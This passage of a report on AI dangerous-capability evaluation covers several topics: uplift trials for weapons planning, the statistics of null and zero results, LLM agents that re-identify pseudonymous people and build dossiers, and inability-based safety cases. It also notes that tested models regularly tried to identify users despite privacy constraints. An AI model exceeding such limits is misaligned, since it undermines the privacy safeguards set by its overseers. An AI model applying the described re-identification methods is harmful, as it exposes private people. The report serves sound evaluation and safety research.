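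The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. The groups for the four domains add up to 531 people, not 527, though a difference of four is too small to matter much. The conclusion mentions 67 experts, but the paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational ones, a total of 78. The expert figures would match if the 11 radiological and 11 nuclear specialists were the same people, and Gupta and colleagues say that the two groups largely overlapped.

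| Group | First day | Second day | People, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with internet search | Revised it with the model | 178 |
| Control only | Wrote a plan with internet search | Did not take part | 178 |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part | 175 |

Gupta and colleagues use this design to measure two kinds of help. Generative uplift is the help a model gives in writing a plan from scratch. They estimate it by comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who worked without the model on the first day. Revisionist uplift is the help a model gives in improving an existing plan. They estimate it by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

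Each plan received four to six ratings from experts who did not know whether its author had used the model. Staff had removed phrases that would have revealed this. Technical experts judged criteria such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Operational experts, many with backgrounds in the military, intelligence or law enforcement, judged whether someone could carry out the plan without being caught.

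For uplift to count as material, the difference on at least one measure had to be both significant at the 5 per cent level after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10 per cent of that measure's range, which is ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. Both conditions had to hold for generative and revisionist uplift alike.

Only the radiological domain met this rule, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as slightly above the threshold. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but gave no technical uplift. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. In every domain, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in at least 19 per cent of the assisted plans, above the study's criterion of 10 per cent, so a developer that looked only at instruction quality would have flagged all four domains.

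Before wider release, the developers added training examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated the content filter. They report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they repeated the test, but they give no figures. Because the changes included a filter, the model may still have the underlying ability.

The rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it could miss real uplift. A model that greatly improved existing plans would not count if it did nothing for people starting from scratch. The ten-point minimum also misses large relative changes in small probabilities. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 2.6 per cent likelihood of causing mass casualties. Even if the plans made without the model had scored zero, the difference would have been too small to count on that measure.

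The revisionist comparison has the opposite weakness, because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. Some of the improvement could have come from the four extra hours of work. Another group that spent the second day with internet search alone would have shown how much the extra time contributed.

Reliability, one of the supporting criteria, depends on thin historical evidence. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold for successful delivery at the share of past plots in which someone had used the weapon, which was 7 per cent for radiological plots, 26 per cent for biological and 55 per cent for chemical. The radiological figure comes from three cases out of 42. The model-assisted radiological plans received an average of 23 per cent, which passed the radiological threshold but would have failed the other two.

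### What a non-significant result leaves open

RAND, OpenAI and Active Site all found no significant uplift on their main outcomes. This may mean that the models did not help, or that the trials were too small to detect an effect. A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent.

Suppose that 5 per cent of novices succeed without a model and 10 per cent succeed with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent level, each group needs about this many people:

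n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small difference requires very large groups.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
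|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 40 per cent | about 80 |
| 5 per cent | 25 per cent | about 45 |
| 5 per cent | 15 per cent | about 140 |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | about 430 |
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent | about 2,300 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks proved much harder than they expected. They calculate that, at the success rates they observed, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with about 6 per cent succeeding, one or two people can swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to about 1.18.

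A rough calculation from the trial's main result puts the largest plausible gain at about 7 percentage points. Before the results were known, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected a gain of 15 points, with 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group succeeding. The trial is good evidence against a gain that large from mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence about whether they doubled a low success rate.

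Researchers who want to show that a model adds little need a test designed for that purpose, such as an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the largest difference between groups they would consider negligible, and declare the groups equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. For safety, only the upper limit matters, because the concern is whether the model makes attackers more successful.

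If the true success rate is 5 per cent in both groups and the margin is 5 percentage points, an equivalence test needs about 235 people per group for 80 per cent power. A margin of 2 points raises this to nearly 1,500. A trial with ten people per group could hardly ever demonstrate equivalence, but it will also seldom find significant uplift, and a developer may be tempted to present that result as reassurance.

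The margin has to come from the threat model, not from statistics. Uplift in a trial also doesn't imply an equal increase in danger to the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found fivefold uplift.

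### Volunteers, unexecuted plans and newer models

The volunteers in all these trials may not show how much a model would help a real attacker. Active Site's participants could work only during their sessions, and Amazon's had a day or two to write what a real attacker might prepare over months. A determined attacker might also learn to use the models better. But Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the Active Site trial, says in a post for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

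Another problem with Amazon's study is that nobody can test whether the plans would work. Gupta and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, but it leaves much uncertainty. Technical experts put the average likelihood of mass casualties from the biological plans at 2.6 per cent, while operational experts put it at 19.6 per cent. Even if the experts are wrong about the absolute chances, averages over many plans can still show whether the model improved them, provided the experts make similar errors for plans made with and without the model.

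Laboratory trials avoid this problem by having people do real work with harmless materials, but they lose some realism. Active Site's participants practised separate tasks and did not have to combine them into a complete project. A model might help more with a whole project because it could keep track of many stages, or it might help less because an early mistake would spoil everything that followed.

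New models also come out faster than anyone can run a trial. Four frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, and participants had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Developers had released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, and the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts may already have been less common. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

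Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the automated tests that developers can repeat for every model. If people's success in the laboratory tended to rise with models' scores on a particular test, developers could use that test with more confidence between trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for the LAB-Bench question sets, and adding another model to a trial costs little once participants are in place. He sees a shortage of skilled staff as the main obstacle, since a team of four spent more than a year on the project. He acknowledges that this schedule suits only releases that a developer can reverse, which excludes open weights.

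Most of the recent evidence also concerns novices, although some of the most serious threat models involve trained teams. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, which a trial of undergraduates would not detect. Righetti considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, dual-use research requires closer oversight, and success is harder to define when the task is to produce something new.

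## Re-identifying people: an assessment worked through

Tests of re-identification can come closer to the actual harm than trials of biological uplift, which have to stop at a proxy task. Volunteers can agree to let a model try to identify them, and they know whether it has found the right person. However, nearly all the results date from 2026.

### Anonymity and the cost of an investigation

A skilled investigator could probably identify many people who post under pseudonyms. But the work takes hours, and hardly anyone would pay for those hours to learn who complained about an employer on a forum. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) argue that this cost has always protected ordinary people's privacy online. The idea is known in U.S. law as practical obscurity. The EU's highest court relied on something similar in 2014, when it ruled that Google had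 to stop listing an old newspaper notice about one man's debt. It reasoned that a search engine that gathers scattered facts can invade someone's privacy even if every fact is public.

Researchers have known for decades that a few details can be enough to identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87 per cent of the U.S. population, and that anonymous Netflix ratings could be matched to public film profiles. Those methods needed data in tables. A person had to read ordinary posts and comments, but language models can now do this.

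Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to spying. Much of the data that would expose people is free, cheap or already held by an agency, but the analysts needed to search and connect it have been expensive. If that expense is what protects people, a model that can do no more than a human investigator can still do harm by doing the same work for less.

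### The threat model

Re-identification covers several tasks. One is finding the name behind an anonymous account, and another is finding a named person's secret account. A third is linking one person's pseudonymous accounts. Profiling means gathering everything that can be found about a named person. A model can also infer someone's job, income or home town from an anonymous account without naming them, a threat Du, Li and colleagues (2026) study in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. A good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

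The actors differ as much as the tasks. A stalker has a single target, a strong motive and plenty of time, and might have done the work by hand anyway. A government that wants to know who is behind thousands of critical accounts may have skilled staff but too few of them. It may also have data that no outside tester can use. According to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, intelligence agencies appear to be using AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, almost entirely in secret. We might therefore learn little about what an agency could do from a test restricted to the open web, even if the test imitates a stalker well.

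### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how well a model identifies people. Recall is the share of identifiable people the model names correctly. Precision is the share of the names it gives that are correct. A model that gives no name when unsure will have higher precision and lower recall.

Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search who each person was. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. (These add up to 337, one short of the total.)

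recall = 226 ÷ 338 ≈ 67 per cent

precision = 226 ÷ (226 + 25) ≈ 90 per cent

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Counting the failures, a correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

These people were easier to find than most pseudonymous writers. They had published the link to their real names, so they had no reason to be careful about what else they wrote. The researchers deleted the link but kept details such as institutions and interests, some of which a whistleblower would never have mentioned. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower in real cases, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply, because a well-calibrated model would not guess wrongly more often about careful people.

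Even if that is right, the agent's precision would not carry over. Suppose it tried 338 careful people and again named 25 wrongly, but named only 34 correctly. Its precision would be about 58 per cent, and anyone acting on its answers would accuse the wrong person about two times in five.

Other tests in the same paper gave lower figures. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was between 25 and 52 per cent, with precision between 72 and 90 per cent. The most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some details. From 33 interviews, the agent proposed 11 names, and Lermen and colleagues judged nine of them correct, though they had no answer key to check against. In the other 22 cases, the agent either refused or failed to find a name, so the count of nine is a poor guide to what the model could have done without its safeguards.

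### Pool size and the chance of a match

Re-identifying someone gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's Hacker News accounts. With 1,000 accounts to choose from, their best method found 68 per cent of them at 90 per cent precision. With 89,000 accounts, it still found 55 per cent. A method from before language models found 0.1 per cent. Extending the trend to a million accounts gives about 45 per cent, but nobody has run that test.

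In that experiment, every person had an account waiting to be found. Outside a test, many people have no second account, and any name the model gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues express the effect in a formula:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match in the pool. Among people with a match, T is the share the model identifies correctly (recall), and W is the share for whom it picks someone else. F is the share of people without a match for whom it names anyone. The table shows the results of 10,000 searches in an invented example where T is 50 per cent, W is 3 per cent and F is 2 per cent.

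| People who have a match | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 300 | 94 per cent |
| One in ten | 500 | 210 | 70 per cent |
| One in a hundred | 50 | 201 | 20 per cent |

The model performs equally well in all three rows. A developer that reports 94 per cent precision without the share of people who had a match omits the number that matters most to an innocent bystander.

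A cautious attacker can respond by acting only on the matches that the model rates most likely to be correct. Lermen and colleagues found that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method would identify about 9 per cent of the people who had one, at 90 per cent precision. The data behind this result are thin. To reach that precision, the model could name somebody for only about one in a million of the people without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such people. Even if the model made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as six in 10,000, which would bring precision below 2 per cent. Lermen and colleagues themselves present their conclusion about such settings as a conjecture.

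The amount a person has written also matters a great deal. When the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them, they found 3 per cent of the people who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The average over all users was 8.5 per cent, which describes neither group well.

### Linking accounts and finding locations

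Anthropic published its tests of these abilities in September 2026, including results for open-weight models from Chinese developers. To test account linkage, it had a model write fictional social media posts for people connected to protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, and asked other models which accounts belonged to the same person. There were 200 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Claude Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was about as good as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind when the fictional people were more careful.

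The median task contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. The company warns that the invented posts were repetitive and unnatural, so the test is better for ranking models than for predicting how they would perform on real accounts.

Anthropic scored account linkage by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). A single score makes models easy to compare, but it doesn't distinguish missed targets from wrong matches, and that difference matters for harm. A model with 90 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall has the same F1 as one with the figures reversed, although the first misses half of its targets and the second gets half of its matches wrong.

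In one location test, models had no tools and had to work out where someone took a photograph. In the other, they had to work out where Twitter users lived, using a week of each user's posts and a restricted search tool. The table gives the median error, so half the guesses were off by less than the figure shown.

| Model | Photos: median error | Photos: within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
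| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7 per cent | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1 per cent | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0 per cent | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9 per cent | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 km | 16.7 per cent | 26.4 km |

For comparison, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street scenes, have a median error of 151 km. Anthropic concludes that the leading models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. The comparison is loose because the players saw different pictures and could look around in them, which should have helped.

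Which column matters depends on who is using the model. A median error of 37 km is small enough for a government to identify the city a critic lives in, but too large for a stalker to find someone's home. Kimi K3 was nearly as good as Opus 5 by the stricter measure, although its median error was twice as large.

From the Twitter posts, at least one of six models placed 135 of the 1,697 users within a kilometre of home. Anthropic attributes 23 of these mostly to luck. Of the other 112, 95 had more or less said where they lived, for example by naming a hall of residence, and for 17 the models relied on dialect and local interests. Those 112 are about 7 per cent of all the users, and any single model presumably found fewer. The posts have been public since 2010, so Anthropic also checked whether the models had memorised them. Given only a pseudonym, no model did better than someone who always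 guessed New York.

### Dossiers on volunteers

The study by Paleka and colleagues, published on 1 December 2026, comes closest to a private investigator's work. Their agent starts with a person's name and writes a dossier, using only sources that anyone can query online. The details are in two news reports, Antipov's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (2026) and 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026). The agent investigated about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read their dossiers in full and filled in a questionnaire. A typical dossier had 12,800 words and cost about $100 to produce.

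The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. They estimated that a person would have needed a median of 30 hours to do the same work. About 80 per cent thought at least one fact was extremely hard to discover, and 27 per cent saw a high potential for harm. The agent occasionally found affairs, relatives people had kept quiet about, and home addresses.

To compare the agent with professionals, Paleka and colleagues hired three investigators, who charged $72 an hour on average. Both had to answer 88 questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI tools. In about four hours per volunteer, at a cost of $284, they answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16. With $70 per volunteer, it answered 78 per cent correctly, including 15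 questions that none of the investigators had answered.

Seven people are a small sample, and asking 88 questions doesn't make up for it, because every question about a person who is hard to investigate will be hard. The investigators also couldn't interview anyone or visit places, as they normally would. If a larger budget improved the agent's results, more time might have improved theirs too. The study is good evidence that the agent is far cheaper for online research of this kind, but it doesn't show that investigators can add nothing.

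The dossiers also contained mistakes, and nearly 97 per cent of the volunteers found at least one. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3 per cent of the claims were false and another 2 per cent were uncertain. Antipov reports that the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused another volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. If 3 per cent of claims are false, a dossier with 300 claims would contain about nine false ones, and a reader who has confirmed a dozen true claims may well believe the false ones too.

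### Cost as the measure of uplift

For re-identification, the number of people an actor can investigate for a given sum is a more useful measure of uplift than the difference in success rates that researchers usually use in biology, because a good investigator with enough time would often succeed without AI. At the prices in Paleka and colleagues' comparison, $10,000 pays for 35 investigations by professionals or 625 by the agent, at the same accuracy. Somebody with one target saves only $268 by using the agent, but also no longer has to find an investigator who will take the job without asking the reason for it.

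Published costs vary widely because they pay for different things.

| What the money bought | Cost |
|---|---|
| The correct name behind a prepared Hacker News profile | $1.50 to $6 |
| Answers to 55 per cent of the questions about one volunteer | $16 |
| A full dossier on a named volunteer | About $100 |
| One confirmed match in an anonymised set of web searches | About €105 |

The last figure comes from *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), a test of search data prepared under the EU's Digital Markets Act. In a motivated intruder test, people act as determined outsiders without special access and try to re-identify individuals in a dataset. The testers had help from an AI model and needed three hours per confirmed match. The study priced that time at the average European hourly labour cost.

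That price includes the time spent on strategy and planning but not the cost of the model's 591 million tokens. Without the planning, a match took two hours, or about €70. The lower figure may be a better guide to the cost of a second attack, since nobody would have to work out the strategy again. Developers who report a cost per identification should therefore state what it includes, including whether it counts failed attempts, and how precise the results were.

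### Ethical limits on testing

The most informative test would have a model try to identify thousands of people who are really trying to stay anonymous, but it would also do the harm it was meant to measure. For this reason, Lermen and colleagues decided against testing truly pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News and Reddit. They used prepared profiles or split one person's comments into two sets. They made an exception for the Anthropic interviews, where an earlier researcher had already identified six people, and they published no names.

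Paleka and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for consent, and the project passed an ethics review. But people who volunteer for such a study may have less to hide than others. Someone hiding from a violent former partner is unlikely to sign up, though the result would matter more to them than to almost anybody. A dossier on one person also contains a good deal about others, and the relatives and former partners who appeared in these dossiers had not necessarily consented.

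Ethical limits can inflate a measurement, because prepared profiles make a model look better than it would against careful people, or depress it, because restrictions on the model make it look worse. In its test with Twitter posts, Anthropic restricted web search and attempts to identify the users, and it suspects that these privacy constraints artificially limited the scores. It expects that models without them would locate people more accurately, and that the gap between the strongest and weaker models might widen. The company is cautious about whether to test this. Its caveat about the constraints applies only to the Twitter test, not to the tests with photos or fictional accounts.

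So the text-location test understates ability by design. In most fields the remedy would be better elicitation, but here the testers had good reasons to limit it. Even so, Anthropic noticed that the models regularly tried to work out who the users were in order to find out where they lived.

Neither Lermen and colleagues nor Paleka and colleagues have released their agents, because anyone could then use them to re-identify people. Other researchers therefore can't easily check the results, and a developer that wants to compare its new model with the published figures has to build its own agent.

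### From whether to how cheaply

No developer of a leading model could now claim that the model cannot re-identify people, because models on sale have already done it. Open-weight models are not far behind on the related tasks that Anthropic tested. Re-identification consists of reading, searching and comparing, which a useful assistant has to do well. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking it because each step can look like an innocent request for a summary or a ranking.

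A developer can still test how cheaply and accurately a model identifies people, and which people it can identify. The bounded claim suggested earlier was that a model with web search and one dollar of computing names fewer than one in a hundred consenting volunteers. That is almost certainly false for volunteers like the Hacker News users, because agents identified two thirds of those users for a few dollars each. It might be true for people who had worked to hide their identities, but nobody has published a test that would settle it.

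Such a claim also has to specify the precision and the pool of people. For example, it could be that "at ten dollars a case and 95 per cent precision, the model names fewer than one in fifty careful volunteers, when only one in ten has a public profile to find". This is clumsy, but a test could contradict it. It would also go out of date quickly, because it may become false if the price of a search halves or people start to post more, even if the model hasn't changed.

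### The arguments about a release threshold

No published company framework appears to set a release threshold for re-identification or surveillance, and METR's list of the threats in company policies doesn't include re-identification. Anthropic has found cases of people misusing AI for surveillance and has added classifiers to block such use. The classifiers limit what customers can do on its platform, but they don't make release depend on a test score. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues think companies should treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a priority and assess the risk before release, as they already do for cyberattacks.

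There is a good case for setting a threshold for re-identification. Nobody can make a name secret again once it is out. Testing is also unusually feasible, because a developer can measure the real outcome with consenting volunteers for a few dollars or a hundred dollars each. The laboratory trial of biology novices cost $1.9 million and measured only a proxy. Without a threshold, a company can publish alarming results and carry on as before.

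The main argument against a threshold is that released models have probably already crossed any reasonable one. Withholding the next model would protect few people while earlier models are still on sale and people have open-weight models on their computers. A threshold would also cover the abilities that make a model useful for research in general, including research by journalists and archivists. Most company frameworks deal with catastrophes, and companies could reasonably argue that usage policies should handle harms to one person at a time. That argument is weaker when a government can afford to investigate everyone who attended a protest.

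Of the volunteers who had read dossiers about themselves, 42 per cent thought that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14 per cent thought that the assistants should usually help.

This capability is already so widespread that a threshold for stopping release is hard to justify, but a threshold for adding safeguards is easier to defend. A developer could commit in advance to closer monitoring or vetted access if a new model halves the cost of a correct identification or starts to find people whom earlier models missed. Neither measure would work for an open-weight model, so the same result would be a reason to delay its release. Websites may be able to do more than model developers. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast anyone can collect users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk downloads, which would raise the cost of an investigation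 whichever model the investigator used.

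## Whether a capability can be ruled out

The re-identification agents proved what they could do by naming people correctly. It is much harder for a developer to show that its model can't do something, because an open-ended claim of that kind covers every prompt, tool, budget, user and later modification of the model. Testing 100 prompts with ten sets of tools, five budgets, five kinds of user and ten ways of retraining the model would mean running 250,000 combinations, and a single combination the testers hadn't thought of could still disprove the claim.

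People can confidently rule out a capability when they understand how something works well enough to exclude whole classes of attempts at once. Engineers know that nobody will pedal an ordinary bicycle faster than sound, and it is just as safe to say that a program that only transcribes speech can't design a virus. Nobody understands general-purpose models this well. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) cites the models' opacity and the huge range of actions open to them as reasons why it is hard to claim that any safety analysis is complete. Testers therefore have to rely mostly on seeing models fail at the tasks they are tested on.

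### Ability and trying

Philosophers have long analysed ability as a conditional, meaning that a person can do something if they would do it when they tried. On this view, a pianist who is asleep can still play the piano. Similarly, an AI model has a capability if, under some combination of prompts, tools and settings, it reliably succeeds whenever it is really attempting the task.

An answer counts as an attempt here if it changes when the relevant facts change and stays the same when only the wording of the question does. This definition need not imply anything about a mind. If testers ask a model why the cells in an experiment died, and it gives the same general advice about hygiene whatever symptoms they describe, it isn't attempting a diagnosis, and the answer doesn't show whether it could make one.

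Testers should therefore set aside refusals and other non-attempts before calculating a model's success rate. They should also report how many they set aside, because a rate based on only a handful of remaining answers is unreliable. They should look for the best prompts and settings for each model separately, because if every model gets the same prompt, the scores depend partly on how well that prompt suits each one.

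On this account, one success does not always prove a capability, because the model may have memorised the answer or guessed it. Testers can check for memorisation by altering the question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. How much reliability they should require depends on the harm. A translation tool has to work nearly every time, but someone making a weapon might need to succeed only once.

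Safety training mainly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task, and has much less effect on how well it performs when it does. A model trained so perfectly that it never attempted the task under any prompt would still have the capability on this account, because it would succeed if it tried. One could reasonably object that an ability nobody can bring out is not an ability. For a release decision, the important factor is the cost of bringing it out through further training. A retrained model is strictly a different model, but if a few hundred dollars of training are enough, the original probably had most of the ability already. A bounded claim should therefore specify a limit on retraining as well as on prompts and tools.

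### What a run of failures shows

Once a claim specifies the task and the conditions, testers can calculate how much a run of failures shows. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

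The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models.

If a model fails all 60 test attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. At that rate, a user who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). For a user who tries 60 times, as the testers did, the chance is about 95 per cent.

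| Failures in testing | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of success in 20 tries at that rate | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 per cent | 64 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 18 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 1 per cent |

These figures are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence, not estimates, and the true rate may be zero. But they show how many failed attempts a test must record to give assurance against a persistent user. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, so even a perfect result on it would leave a rate of about one in 700 possible. If a model produced harmful output once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 520 prompts would miss the problem 59 per cent of the time.

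Readers can't apply the rule to a published zero unless they know what the developer counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from developers' reports. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a Google report, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the challenge's complexity. None of these figures can be used directly as n in the formula, and a bare "0 per cent" could be a small number rounded down.

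### When the calculation fails

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent. But 60 attempts may be ten tries at each of six tasks. If the model lacks a fact that one task requires, it will probably fail all ten tries, so they provide little more evidence than one try. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tries per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten tries per task and a correlation of 0.1, 60 attempts count as about 32 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. If all ten tries at a task always had the same result, 60 attempts would count as six, and the limit would be about 39 per cent.

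Expert testers who adapt each question to the last answer have a similar problem. As Kaur points out, an expert who asks a hundred questions this way has run only one trial. To get a second independent trial, someone else would have to start from the beginning.

The user's 20 tries may not be independent either. If they all fail for the same reason, 64 per cent is too high. But users can also build on earlier progress. Suppose a task has four steps, and a model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a step each time it tries one. Its chance of finishing within 20 tries is about 0.15 per cent if every failure sends it back to the start, and about 13 per cent if it keeps the steps it has passed.

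*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is started at the beginning of each of four steps and fails ten times at each. The developer wants 97.5 per cent confidence that the model's chance of completing the whole task is no more than 1 per cent. The 40 failures support that claim for up to 169 tries if each failure wipes out all progress, but for only ten if progress is kept. Many real projects are somewhere in between. Working software survives a failure at the next step, while a scientist may have to restart a contaminated cell culture from scratch.

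These results also depend on the model doing no better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, which the test can't confirm. More generally, the rule of three applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how close the tests are to what attackers would ask. Unrepresentative tasks can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its test tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work and reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

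Finally, somebody has to recognise a correct answer. A programmer who receives 20 answers can run each of them and keep the one that works. A novice with 20 explanations for a failed experiment might need weeks in the laboratory to find the right one, so 64 per cent would be the chance of receiving a correct answer, not of benefiting from it. Graders can also mark an unusual but correct answer as a failure, in which case the testers' count of zero successes is wrong.

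Better tests can make a negative result stronger without thousands of attempts. Suppose a test gives a positive result for 90 per cent of models that have a capability and 10 per cent of those that don't. An evaluator who starts at even odds would put the chance that the model has the capability at 10 per cent after one negative result, and at about 1 per cent after two independent ones. Kaur calculates that one negative result from this test is about as strong evidence as 4,400 harmless answers in an ordinary test for distinguishing a model that does harm once in 1,000 attempts from one that does so once in 2,000.

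To find out whether a procedure is this good, developers have to try it on a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, they often build such models but almost never report how many of them the test detects. This omission seems harder to excuse than a small sample, since the developers already have the models they need.

### Arguing from inability

Even an excellent test supports a claim only about the conditions it covers, while the public worries about what a model could do under any conditions. Some developers try to address this by identifying a skill that the harm requires and showing that the model lacks it. Others assume that a model has the capability once it comes close. A third view is that developers should judge the risk that remains after safeguards, rather than the capability itself.

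The first approach borrows the safety case from industries that have to show that a dangerous system is safe enough to operate. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes four kinds of argument that AI developers could use: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe (an inability argument), that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. In the inability argument described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and gives evidence that the model falls short of each one.

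An inability argument works because a project fails if any necessary step fails. If a group has a 1 per cent chance of completing one necessary step, its chance of completing the whole project can't exceed 1 per cent, however good it is at the other steps. Testers can then concentrate on that step.

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The developer starts with the easiest ways a model could cause serious harm, because a model that can't support a basic attack is unlikely to support an advanced one. Each scenario specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the attacker is a technical person without security training, and the developer has to show that the model doesn't raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer chooses proxy tasks, measures how people at each level perform on them, and checks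 whether the model reaches the apprentice's score. Experts have to confirm that the tasks represent the real work well and that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

The template also requires the developer to list "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might be wrong. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on, or a foreign state may have better data for retraining the model than the evaluators do. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively, so that a model could get somewhat better after release without becoming dangerous. For unforeseen kinds of attack, they rely on monitoring and on procedures for revising the safety case and taking the model offline.

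The Frontier Model Forum's guide has an equivalent, the bottleneck assessment, which tests whether a model can remove an obstacle that experts believe now prevents severe harm. In biology, developers may compare novices who use the model with people with doctorates in the field. If the novices remain far behind, the bottleneck is probably still there, provided that people well below expert level aren't dangerous. A developer could also give its claim a margin and an expiry date. In an invented example, it might claim that for the next six months, science graduates using the unfiltered model on a fixed budget will complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks less than half as often as trained technicians. A trial could contradict this claim, and the expiry date would show when to repeat the trial.

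### Substitutes, combinations and missing scenarios

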